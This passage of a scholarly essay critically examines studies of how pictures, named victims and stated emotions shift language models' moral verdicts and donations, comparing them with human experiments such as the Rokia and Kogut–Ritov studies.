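He and Elinor Amit tested this idea in three experiments, reported in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012). In the first, people who tend to think in images, as measured by matched visual and verbal memory tasks, gave more non-utilitarian verdicts than people who tend to think in words. In the second, interfering with visual thinking reduced non-utilitarian verdicts, while interfering with verbal thinking did not have the same effect. The third indicated that people picture the harm the agent must do more than the good it will achieve, which would explain why imagery usually favours non-utilitarian verdicts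 even though a dilemma contains victims on both sides. A vivid description of the people the agent could save may counter this tendency by giving readers a picture they would not otherwise form.

Yang and colleagues' experiment with drawn scenes allows a rough comparison with vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. They tested six models under three conditions. In the text condition, the model read a short dilemma. In the picture condition, it saw a scene drawn in the style of a sandbox video game, with the dilemma's text inside the image. In the caption condition, it first described the picture and copied out its text, then answered from that written account. If a result changed only when the model saw the picture directly, the extra written detail in a caption could not explain the change.

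Of the dataset's 84,240 items, 2,105 were used to test whether models respond to the number of lives at stake. These items covered nine dilemmas and seven ratios of lives saved to lives lost. With captions, most models still acted more often when more lives could be saved. With pictures, several models lost this sensitivity, including Llama 3.2 90B and LLaVA 34B. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely kept it, and Qwen3-VL 32B was more consistent than its 8B version.

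Pictures also made models respond less to other features that affect people's judgments. The table shows Yang and colleagues' estimates, converted to changes in the odds that a model acts.

| Feature and model | Text | Caption | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is a means, not a side effect (Llama 3.2 90B) | −34% | −21% | +6% |
| The agent benefits from acting (LLaVA 34B) | −16% | −5% | +58% |

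In text, Llama's answers supported acting less when the harm was the means of saving others, as people's answers do. With pictures, that difference disappeared. Amit and Greene's account would suggest the opposite, since a clearer image of the victim should make people less willing to use someone as a means.

Yang and colleagues did not show the pictures to people, which limits the comparison with people. The pictures might not make human viewers less utilitarian. Their game-style figures may not move viewers much, and each scene shows the people on both sides of the dilemma, whereas Amit and Greene's explanation depends on people picturing mainly the victim.

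In a trolley case that varied the characters' race, gender and profession as well as their number, character details accounted for 58% of the influence on Qwen3-VL 8B's decisions with captions and 95% with pictures. The share due to the number of characters fell from about 22% to less than 5%. These figures don't establish that pictures made the model respond more to individuals, because the share for character details can also grow when the model responds less to everything else. In a separate test that changed one feature at a time, preferences such as saving a child over an adult almost vanished with pictures.

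Refusals changed too little to explain these results, although Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures bypass safety training. In one part of the dataset, Gemini refused 1.06% of the moral questions in text and 0.51% with pictures. In another, it refused 0.55% in text and 0.06% with pictures.

A more serious possibility is that the models had trouble reading the text inside the pictures. When asked to copy it out, every model scored at least 95% on the part of the dataset that varied the number of lives, so misreading probably doesn't explain why they ignored the numbers there. But on the trolley cases with varied characters, GPT-4o-mini scored only 67% and Llama 84%, partly because models sometimes refused the copying task. A model may also copy text correctly when that is its only task but make less use of it when it has to give a verdict. None of the three conditions shows the text as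 an image without a scene, or a scene beside ordinary typed text. Adding both would show whether the models respond differently because they can see the victims or because they have to read the dilemma from an image.

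## A named child compared with millions in need

Charity appeals are another way to study vivid description, because an appeal can present the same famine through one hungry child or through statistics about millions. Psychologists call the tendency to give more when shown the child the identifiable victim effect. Comparing donations tests whether a concrete person moves readers more than an abstract total, though a donation is not a verdict on an act.

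### How strong the effect is in people

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some people read statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others saw a photograph of Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read that their money would go to her. Donations averaged $2.83 among those who read about Rokia and $1.17 among those who read the statistics, a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

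In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked 247 Israeli students what they would contribute towards life-saving treatment for one sick child or for eight. Adding an age, a name and a photograph raised the average offer for one child from 47 to 84 shekels, but left the offer for eight children at about 44. Adding only the age and name made no statistically clear difference.

Neither result has replicated well. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Sympathy and callousness* lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiment, by Maier and colleagues (2024), which found no effect. The upper end of its confidence interval was a d of only about 0.11. A preregistered replication of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, with 2,003 Americans, found no difference in willingness to contribute between an identified child and an unidentified one. *The elusive power of the individual victim*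 reports two more experiments in which appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many.

A meta-analysis of 41 earlier comparisons found a small average effect, with a correlation of 0.05 (d of about 0.10). The correlation was 0.10 (d of about 0.20) for single identified victims. A model that gives far more to Rokia than to the millions would therefore match the 2006 campus sample but might not resemble people in general.

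### Sixteen models with five dollars each

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) adapted these experiments for 16 models from nine developers. Its ten experiments produced 51,955 usable replies. In the basic version, the prompt tells the model that it has just earned $5 for a survey and can donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The prompt then gives either the statistics from the original letter or the description of Rokia or a similar child, without a photograph.

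On average, the models gave $4.06 to the named child (standard deviation 1.28) and $3.79 in response to the statistics (1.16). With groups of equal size, the effect size is

d = (4.06 − 3.79) / √((1.28² + 1.16²) / 2) = 0.27 / 1.22 = 0.22.

The models' pooled effect is about the same size as the older human average for single victims, which is a correlation of 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan describes the models' effect as about twice the human one, but the paper reports the 0.10 as a d instead of a correlation.

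Even the d of 0.22 is uncertain. An appendix splits the experiment's 3,726 trials by temperature, and recombining its figures gives averages of about $3.55 and $3.38, for a d of about 0.13. The tables for individual models cover only about half of the trials, so the 0.22 may come from a subset.

The individual models differ much more than the pooled figure suggests:

| Model | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
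|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | $0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
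| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

The pooled d of 0.22 doesn't describe any of these models, because it averages large gaps in one direction with smaller gaps in the other. A different choice of 16 models would have given a different number. The pooled standard deviation also includes differences in how generous the models are overall, which are unrelated to the appeal. The plain average of the 16 separate values of d is 0.37.

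Some of the individual values are also fragile. Kimi's is based on 35 trials. GPT-5.2 gave more to the named child at temperature zero (d = 0.44) but much less at 0.7 (d = −1.57), while GPT-OSS-120B shifted the other way, from −0.39 to 2.64. Raiyan suggests that the two settings bring out conflicting tendencies in these models.

The published figures suggest that each model's trials repeated the same few answers. In the tables split by temperature, nearly every average is a multiple of 20 cents, which is what would happen if each appeal came in five versions and a model gave the same whole-dollar answer every time it read a given version. The effect sizes also fit this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B's effect size of 2.64 follows exactly if it always gave the named child $5 and its five answers to the statistics were, for instance, $2, $2, $2, $3 and $5. The 100 trials per model at the higher temperature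 would then contain only about ten separate answers. A model that never varies at a temperature of 0.7 should give the same answers at zero, but GPT-OSS-120B's average for the statistics was $2.80 at one setting and $4.20 at the other. Perhaps the two settings used different prompts, or the software counted stored replies more than once. Either way, the p-values for single models are far too small.

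### The ceiling at five dollars

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the full $5 on every trial. They may favor neither the child nor the millions, or they may strongly favor one, but the $5 limit makes it impossible to tell. Excluding them raises the pooled d from 0.22 to 0.27.

The ceiling can also inflate d, as near-identical answers did for GPT-3.5 on Greene's dilemmas. Llama 3 70B Instruct gave the named child $5 every time, and when Raiyan told it to think step by step, its d reached 6.37, which the paper rightly treats as an artefact. A larger budget, such as $500, would help with both problems, as would reporting the gap in dollars.

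### Does instruction tuning strengthen the effect?

Raiyan concludes that training on human preferences amplifies the effect, perhaps because the people who rate a model's answers reward warmth. The main evidence is one matched pair, Llama 3 70B before and after instruction tuning, in which d rises from 0.47 to 1.38.

In dollars, the change almost disappears. The base model gave the named child 86 cents more than the statistics, and the instruction-tuned model gave 99 cents more. What changed was the spread, which fell from about $1.83 to $0.72. Instruction tuning made this model more generous to both causes and more consistent, but there is little sign that it made the model more partial to the child. (The ceiling leaves some room for doubt, since the tuned model might have given the child more than $5 if it could.)

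The other matched pair is uninformative because Llama 3 8B Base produced only 18 usable replies at temperature zero and often failed to follow the reply format, while its instruction-tuned version always gave the maximum. Raiyan also cites the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, whose d was −0.19. OpenAI had tuned both to follow instructions, so that contrast can at most show an effect of size.

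### Do reasoning models reverse it?

The paper's abstract states that reasoning models invert the effect. The strongest support comes from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as V3. R1 gave 30 cents less to the named child than to the statistics, while V3 gave the child 71 cents more.

Other reasoning models contradict the claim. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released as a reasoning model, has the largest dollar gap in favour of the child. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 also reason before answering, and both favoured the child. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned the other way, but both can answer with or without extended reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about reasoning unless we know which setting was used. Claude's "inversion" is also a difference of five cents. The 16 models also differ in developer, size and training, and a simple division into reasoning and non-reasoning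 models does not fit the results.

### Thinking step by step

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only the instructions. Raiyan did this with 8,238 trials, pooled here over all models:

| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
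| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step prompting nearly tripled the effect, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider how many people the model could help and "the most effective use of charitable dollars", which one would expect to favour the millions. Only the utilitarian instruction removed the effect.

Dual-process theory predicts that deliberation should weaken a response to a vivid individual, and Small and colleagues found a similar effect in people. In their fourth experiment, 165 people either solved arithmetic problems or wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading the appeal. Those who wrote about their feelings gave Rokia $2.34 on average, and those who did arithmetic gave her roughly a dollar less. The task made no clear difference to donations prompted by statistics.

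Raiyan repeated this with the models and found a difference in the same direction. They gave the named child $3.35 after the feeling words and $2.84 after the arithmetic. Neither experiment had a group with no task, so neither can show directly whether the feeling words raised giving or the arithmetic lowered it. In two other experiments, people who did no task gave Rokia $2.83 and $2.38, close to or above the figure after feeling words, so calculation probably lowered their giving. The models gave the named child $3.00 without a task, which suggests that the feeling words raised their giving more than the arithmetic lowered it.

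The utilitarian instruction also closed the gap differently from calculation in people. The instruction raised donations for the statistics by 40 cents and donations to the named child by 15 cents, whereas calculation led people to give the child less. The two manipulations aren't equivalent, because an instruction to think about cost-effectiveness gives a model reasons to help large numbers of people and an arithmetic problem about a moving object doesn't.

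Raiyan attributes the effect of ordinary prompting to a buildup of sympathy, with each written step adding another sympathetic thought. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet checked this against the reasoning the models wrote. The reply format required the donation on the first line and the explanation on the last, so a model that followed it and had no hidden reasoning stage chose the amount before writing any reasons. For such a model, the effect must come from the wording of the instruction. To test whether the reasoning matters, researchers could let the models write it first, then delete or swap it before the models choose an amount.

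### Telling the model about the effect

Half of the people in the original Rokia experiment first read a short lesson explaining that specific people move us more than statistics do. The lesson cut donations to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, which brought them close to the donations people made in response to statistics. Those barely changed ($1.17 without the lesson, $1.26 with it).

The same lesson had the reverse effect on the models. Donations to the named child did not change, donations for the statistics fell by 18 cents, and the gap widened from 36 cents to 54. The human and model results share only a fall in total giving, though Raiyan presents the second as a close replication of the first. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, responded as people had, by giving less to the child.

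A lesson about neglected statistics can make a model neglect them more, possibly because the model treats the lesson as a description of how people behave and imitates it. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt instructs the model to answer "naturally and honestly as a person would", which may encourage this. Imitation would also fit the finding that when the models were asked about the effect, 94.5% of their replies showed knowledge of it. However, the question named the effect and asked whether the model was aware of it, which makes "yes" an easy answer. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the lesson without the instruction to answer as a person would.

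Telling the models to be consistent did little to reduce their preference for identifiable victims. In another experiment, the prompt called this preference irrational and told the model to put money where it would do the most good. The effect remained at d = 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 under two versions of the lesson that only described the bias. Presenting both causes side by side did not remove the preference either. When the models had to divide $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the millions in need and themselves, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28.

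Raiyan's closing table of remedies lists the arithmetic task as cutting the effect from 0.51 to 0.08, but 0.51 is the difference between the two tasks for the named child, not the gap between the child and the statistics. It also lists the lesson as reducing the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, but the experiment found that the lesson widened the gap.

### One child, eight children, three million

Raiyan varied only the number of hungry children described in Mali, from one child to three million. Average donations fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of children. That number explained only 6% of the variation in donations overall, but it explained a third of the variation for Llama 3 70B and none for Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3 235B.

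People show a similar pattern. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found a negative effect of group size. *Compassion Fade* attributes such results to attention, arguing that one person with a face and a name forms a coherent impression that a group does not. In Raiyan's example prompts, though, the single child has a name and an age (Amara, aged 6) and the 100,000 children do not, so losing those details may explain part of the decline.

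The paper treats donations that rise with the number of people in need as the rational pattern, which is doubtful. In a trolley case, the number of people on the track is the number the agent can save. Here, $5 buys about the same amount of food whether a hundred children are hungry or three million, so a careful donor could reasonably give the same to both. Flat donations therefore don't necessarily show a failure to notice the numbers, though donations that fall as the number grows are harder to defend.

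The test with eight children is closer to Kogut and Ritov's study, in which identification increased students' contributions only for a single child. Identifying the children with full descriptions raised the models' donations from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child and from $3.13 to $3.59 for eight. Unlike the students, the models gave more in both cases, and the increase was, if anything, larger for the group.

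A further experiment added details about one child step by step. Adding an age raised donations by 38 cents. Gender, a name and a home town then lowered them to $3.27, and a full life story raised them again to $3.62. So a name by itself did not make the models more generous. Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue", which describes it but does not explain it. The first rise may not be due to identification, because the paper's main text gives the starting description as "a person in need" (an appendix gives it as "a child"), and an age of seven tells the model that the person is a child. The full story also adds that the child, Rokia, weighs 28 pounds, which indicates how ill she is.

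The basic comparison has the same weakness as adding vivid suffering to rule-breaking dilemmas. The appeal for Rokia includes a promise that her life "will be changed for the better" by the gift, while the statistical appeal includes no such promise. A donor who cared only about results might therefore prefer the appeal for Rokia.

The mismatch is worse in an experiment that compared children in the United States, Moldova and Mali. The prompt offered a chance to pay for "the medical treatment described below", but the statistical versions described only rates of poverty and illness, not a treatment. This experiment produced by far the largest pooled effects, with a d of 1.26 for the American child, 1.14 for the Moldovan and 0.99 for the Malian. The effect declined with distance, though one model, GPT-OSS-20B, accounts for much of the decline. The effects are probably so large partly because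 of the prompt.

### What a model's distress ratings can mean

In the experiment with one child or eight, the models chose a donation and then rated their own reactions, scoring statements such as "I feel upset" and "I feel compassion toward the victim(s) described" from 1 to 7. Raiyan then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Distress accounted for 27% of the effect of identification on donations, and empathy for 6%. Raiyan compares this with Kogut and Ritov's finding that people's donations were associated with their rated distress but not their rated empathy.

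The mediation analysis assumes, without testing, that the ratings influenced the donation. But each reply gave the donation first, so the ratings on later lines cannot have caused it. It is more likely that the donation influenced the ratings, with a model that had just written "$5" then giving ratings that suit a generous donor. A model could also settle both answers in a hidden reasoning stage before replying, but the analysis can't detect that.

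Ratings of feelings are imperfect evidence in people too. Kogut and Ritov warned that social norms affect how much sympathy people report. In their experiments, distress and giving correlated at 0.30 and 0.23, so distress accounted for 9% and 5% of the variation in giving. Small and colleagues found no clear difference in rated feelings between people who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics, even though their donations differed greatly. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying victims raised emotion ratings but not willingness to donate, and asking about emotions first changed how much people were willing to give.

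Ratings also correlate with donations differently in the models than in people. In the Rokia experiment, feelings and donations correlated most strongly for the identified child (0.55, against 0.39 for the statistics). In the models, the correlation was 0.35 for the named child and 0.59 for the statistics. Raiyan notes that the ceiling may have lowered the named child's correlation. Pooling the models also affects these figures, because a model that gives high numbers to everything will produce a correlation across models even if its own ratings and donations never vary together.

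The ratings show that models associate a detailed story about a sick child with more words of distress, much as human readers would. Researchers could ask for the ratings in a separate session to test whether they predict donations the model has not yet made. Even if the ratings predicted donations, they might not correspond to any emotion-like state inside the model. Researchers would have to look for such a state in its activations.

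## Stories in which the narrator states an emotion

The emotional details in charity appeals and rule-breaking dilemmas mostly concern people who need help, but a story can also state what the person being judged feels. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang added emotion words to several thousand one-sentence stories and had seven models rate how acceptable the narrator's conduct was. They conclude that positive emotions raise models' ratings, negative emotions lower them, and people show no such pattern. The first two claims hold for most of the averages, but the claim about people is based on four annotators.

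### Twelve emotions and four templates

Most of the stories come from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday situations that includes posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each situation has a score from 0 to 4 for how widely people would agree on the moral verdict. Saim and Jiang call situations with scores below 3 contested, and they mainly used the 4,678 contested situations from that forum. In one, the narrator disowns foster parents who keep pressing the narrator and their partner to have children. Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, taken from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions with agreed answers.

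For each story, GPT-5.1 picked one of six positive emotions (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief) and one of six negative ones (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness). It then added each emotion to the story using one of four templates: "Feeling [emotion]", "Out of [emotion]", "In my [emotion]", or an adverb such as "angrily". For example, the two new versions of a story about buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one start "Feeling joy, I am buying" and "Feeling remorse, I am buying". No version explains why the narrator feels that way.

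GPT-5.1 was instructed to choose emotions that were plausible but made a strong moral contrast, so the shifts are probably larger than randomly chosen emotions would produce. Individual emotions are also hard to compare, because GPT-5.1 may have given anger and sadness to different kinds of story.

### Average shifts and their exceptions

The models rated every version from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the average rating for the contested situations moved from the original, with and without the two emotions that most often had the opposite of the expected effect.

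| Model | Positive | Positive, without relief | Negative | Negative, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | +1.24 | −1.15 | −1.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | +1.24 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.90 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +1.01 | +0.15 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | +0.60 | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | +0.23 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.17 | −0.37 |

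GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B gave slightly higher ratings under negative emotion, and Gemini 3 Flash gave slightly lower ones under positive emotion. All three exceptions disappear when relief and remorse are left out, although the resulting shifts for GPT-OSS-20B (−0.04) and Gemini (+0.01) are practically zero.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect of remorse alone. If remorse makes up a share w of the negative versions, and the other five emotions shift ratings by m on average, then

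remorse shift = m + (overall shift − m) / w.

For Qwen-3-30B, m is −0.38 and the overall shift is +0.15. Saim and Jiang write that they used the emotions uniformly, which suggests that remorse's share, w, is about one sixth. At that share, remorse would have raised this model's ratings by about 2.8 points. If remorse made up a third of the negative versions, the rise would still be 1.2 points. Assuming that relief's share is also one sixth, the same calculation gives a drop for relief in five of the seven models, ranging from 0.2 points in Llama 3.3 70B to 1.2 in Qwen-3-30B.

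The emotional versions differ from the originals in grammar as well as emotion. The original puppy story has no subject, while both emotional versions are full sentences with "I". Retelling a story from another point of view can change a model's verdict, so this difference might matter too. Comparing the two emotional versions with each other largely avoids the problem. All seven models rated the positive version higher, by 2.36 points in Qwen-3-8B, 0.36 in GPT-5.1 and 0.05 in Gemini.

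Saim and Jiang also conclude that larger models are less susceptible. This fits the two Llama models, but average shifts are a poor measure of susceptibility. Qwen-3-30B's average shift under negative emotion is close to zero because large rises and falls cancelled out. Its typical shift was 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for Qwen-3-8B. These typical shifts are root mean squares calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. GPT-5.1's typical shift was 0.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with the description of it as nearly immune.

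Some of that movement may be noise. None of the versions adds an unemotional phrase such as "Feeling hungry", so the size of the noise floor is unknown. The prompt, which drew attention to the added emotions, may also have produced some of it. GPT-5.1 was in the unusual position of rating sentences it had written itself. (In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the model that edited their stories out of the judging for this kind of reason.)

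The effect also appears in stories where people broadly agree on the verdict. In these, positive emotion raised Llama 3.1 8B's ratings by 1.18 points and negative emotion lowered them by 0.87. The corresponding figures for Qwen-3-8B were 0.97 and 0.64.

### Feelings as information

Saim and Jiang explain the general pattern with affect-as-information theory, which is associated with the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and holds that people treat their feelings as information about whatever they are judging. Someone in a bad mood may mistake the mood for a reaction to the act and judge the act more harshly. In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar distinguish between the modest claim that emotions follow from moral judgments and the stronger claim that emotions amplify them. Affect-as-information theory needs something like the stronger claim, because it requires feelings to influence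 judgments.

The theory concerns the feelings of the person who judges, but in these stories the narrator has the feeling. A reader who learns that a parent felt joy while cutting off a teenage daughter's internet access may feel no joy, and may well be appalled. The theory would therefore predict higher ratings for joyful narrators only if the model treated the narrator's mood as its own. Saim and Jiang suggest a simpler mechanism that doesn't require the model to have a mood. In their account, models have learned statistical associations in human writing between emotion words and approval or disapproval.

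Qwen-3-8B's ratings moved in the direction the theory predicts in 79% of situations. Gemini's did in about half, and GPT-5.1's did least often. The theory therefore describes one small model well but the two strongest models poorly.

Saim and Jiang meant the emotions to be separate from the act, but in many of the sentences the two seem connected. "Out of anger" gives a motive, and remorse in the puppy story sounds like remorse about buying the puppy. Most readers would take these emotions as integral to the case, in the terms used for human experiments.

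### Contrast collapse and contrast flip

A shift in ratings is less worrying if the ratings still separate reasonable claims from unreasonable ones. The ETHICS claims can be used to test this because they come in sets of four nearly identical sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one set, the narrator feels justified in expecting a boyfriend to take her to dinner, and only the reason changes. Saim and Jiang gave all four sentences in a set the same pair of emotions. The ratings below are invented.

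| Reason for expecting dinner | Agreed answer | Original | "Feeling love" | "Feeling anger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is their anniversary | Reasonable | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| It is her birthday | Reasonable | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| His brother has died | Unreasonable | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| She cheated on him | Unreasonable | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Gap between the averages | | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The gap G is the average rating of the reasonable claims minus the average rating of the unreasonable ones. Contrast collapse occurs when emotion reduces |G|, which happens under both love and anger. Contrast flip occurs when G changes sign. This happens only under anger, where the model rates the unreasonable claims higher.

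Saim and Jiang measured these rates:

| Model | Collapse, positive | Collapse, negative | Flip, positive | Flip, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 51% | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 52% | 40% | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 42% | 14% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% | 30% | 4% | 3% |

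The collapse rates look alarming but are hard to interpret. If an added phrase only changed the ratings at random, the gap would be as likely to shrink as to grow, so it would shrink in up to half of the sets. Only three of the fourteen rates exceed half, the highest being Gemini's 58% under negative emotion. The share of sets in which the gap grew would show whether emotion tends to blur the distinction.

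Flips are better evidence of trouble, and they occur mostly in the three smallest models. According to the paper's abstract, emotion can reverse up to 20% of binary moral judgments. That figure is the rate for Llama 3.1 8B under negative emotion, or about 50 of the 252 sets of four, and it is based on average ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. It also includes some harmless cases, because a set counts as flipped if the emotion produces a tie or corrects an order the model had wrong at first.

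Qwen-3-30B's results show why flips and average shifts need separate measures. Positive emotion raised the model's ratings of the ETHICS claims by 0.79 points on average, but only 3% of the sets flipped, so its ratings must mostly have risen for both reasonable and unreasonable claims.

In general, though, positive emotions raised ratings more for unreasonable claims, and negative emotions lowered them more for reasonable claims, so both narrowed the gap between the two kinds of claim. The limits of the scale probably explain part of this, since a claim already rated 6 has little room to rise and one rated 2 has little room to fall.

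### Remorse, relief and the narrator's character

Whether these shifts are mistakes depends on what the emotion word means to a reader. On one view, it should not matter, so every shift is an error, including the ones that seem humane. The models had to rate how acceptable an act was, and buying a puppy from a breeder has the same effects on shelter dogs whether the buyer is joyful or sad. The argument is strongest for the ETHICS claims, where someone who has no right to expect dinner after cheating on a partner does not gain that right by feeling love.

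The other view is that the emotion word is evidence about the narrator. A parent who cuts off a child's internet access out of compassion probably has a different reason from one who does it out of anger, and may do it in a different way. People also consider what they infer about someone's character when they assign blame. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) found that the consequences of an act affected people's judgments more when they had inferred bad character. On this view, a model that ignored the emotion would discard relevant information.

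The word's general tone does not easily explain why remorse raises ratings, since remorse is an unpleasant emotion. *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'?*, a philosophical analysis of remorse, holds that remorseful people believe they have seriously wronged someone and are to blame. If the narrator is right, remorse is evidence that the act was worse than it looked. The models' higher ratings therefore make more sense as credit for the narrator's conscience than as a judgment of the act.

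People give similar credit. In an experiment in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, about 275 participants read about someone who blamed another person. They rated the blamer's moral character higher if the blamer admitted to past wrongdoing (standardised effect 0.65). Saim and Jiang explain relief in a similar way. They suggest that a relieved narrator seems to have expected trouble, and so to have known that the act was wrong. They think models may also treat a narrator's pride or joy in a questionable act as a sign of callousness.

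The results for unreasonable claims give this account some support. Remorse raised GPT-OSS-20B's ratings by 1.70 points when the claim was unreasonable but by only 0.53 when it was reasonable. This would make sense if the model treated remorse as mitigating, since someone with nothing to regret gains less by showing regret. But the ratings of reasonable claims may also have had less room to rise. The compassion results fit the account too. Compassion usually raised ratings, but it lowered GPT-OSS-20B's ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.48 points, so this model was not simply raising its ratings in response to a pleasant word.

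In an experiment, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added short remarks to Reddit posts and found that self-justification increased blame. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had tried to steer his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with this assertion of innocence, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. This effect resembles the penalty for relief or pride. But self-critical remarks also tended to increase blame, although one might expect them to work like remorse.

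The difference may come from what the models were asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked who was at fault, and a narrator who admits to having "messed up" has given evidence of their own fault. A model rating acceptability has more room to reward the admission. Researchers could test this by asking the same models, about the same stories, how wrong the act was, who was at fault and how good a person the narrator is. If remorse improved only the models' judgment of the narrator's character, they would be using it sensibly.

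Another test would give the narrator an emotion with an unrelated cause, such as sadness about a football result. This should barely affect a model that treats emotion as evidence about the act, but should affect a model that reacts to the emotion word as much as before. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) goes further and keeps the added text outside the story. Its prompts place a passage unrelated to the narrator before the instructions to judge a Reddit post.

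Even a sensible response to remorse is easy to exploit. Narrators can easily say they feel remorse, and a model has no tone of voice or later conduct to check the claim against. Courts face the same problem with defendants' statements of remorse.

### Four annotators and one hundred stories

For a human comparison, Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 of the contested situations in all three versions, which gave 1,200 ratings. The table shows each person's average rating of the original stories and how much it changed when the narrator stated an emotion.

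| Annotator | Average for the originals | Shift under positive emotion | Shift under negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 3.55 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 4.07 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 3.87 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| All four | 3.82 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Only the first annotator followed the pattern that Saim and Jiang attribute to models. On average, positive emotion raised the ratings by 0.20 points and negative emotion by 0.25. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not shift systematically and that models therefore have an "alignment gap".

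The four annotators did shift, however, and their average shifts were about as large as GPT-5.1's. The fourth annotator's rise of 0.85 points under negative emotion is larger than the corresponding shift in six of the seven models. But the four did not all shift in the same direction under negative emotion.

Four people are also too few to establish that people in general lack one. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average shift under negative emotion runs from −0.50 to +0.99. Five of the seven models have averages inside that range. Having each person rate 100 stories tells us a lot about that person but does little to narrow the interval. The data are still evidence against the idea that most people penalise negative emotion as heavily as Qwen-3-8B does.

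People and models seem to agree more on the effects of single emotions. Remorse and compassion raised the ratings of all four annotators, compassion by between 0.3 and 1.9 points, and these two emotions also raised the models' ratings most clearly. People and models seem to differ on anger, which consistently lowered the models' ratings, while the annotators' average shifts ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6. If the emotions were evenly spread, each of these human averages covers only about 17 stories, so some of the disagreement over anger could be chance.

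The annotators rated all three versions of each story, and the models also saw all three together, although the paper's main text describes their ratings as independent. People who recognise a story may repeat their earlier rating to be consistent, while a model that has just read an instruction to consider the added emotions may give the versions different ratings. A better comparison would show each person only one version of each story and show the model each version in a separate session, but it would need many more people.

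### Do models overlook emotion or overreact to it?

Saim and Jiang present their result as the opposite of an earlier one in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), which they cite as finding that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had seven models judge 10,826 posts from the same Reddit forum and compared the models' verdicts with those of Reddit users.

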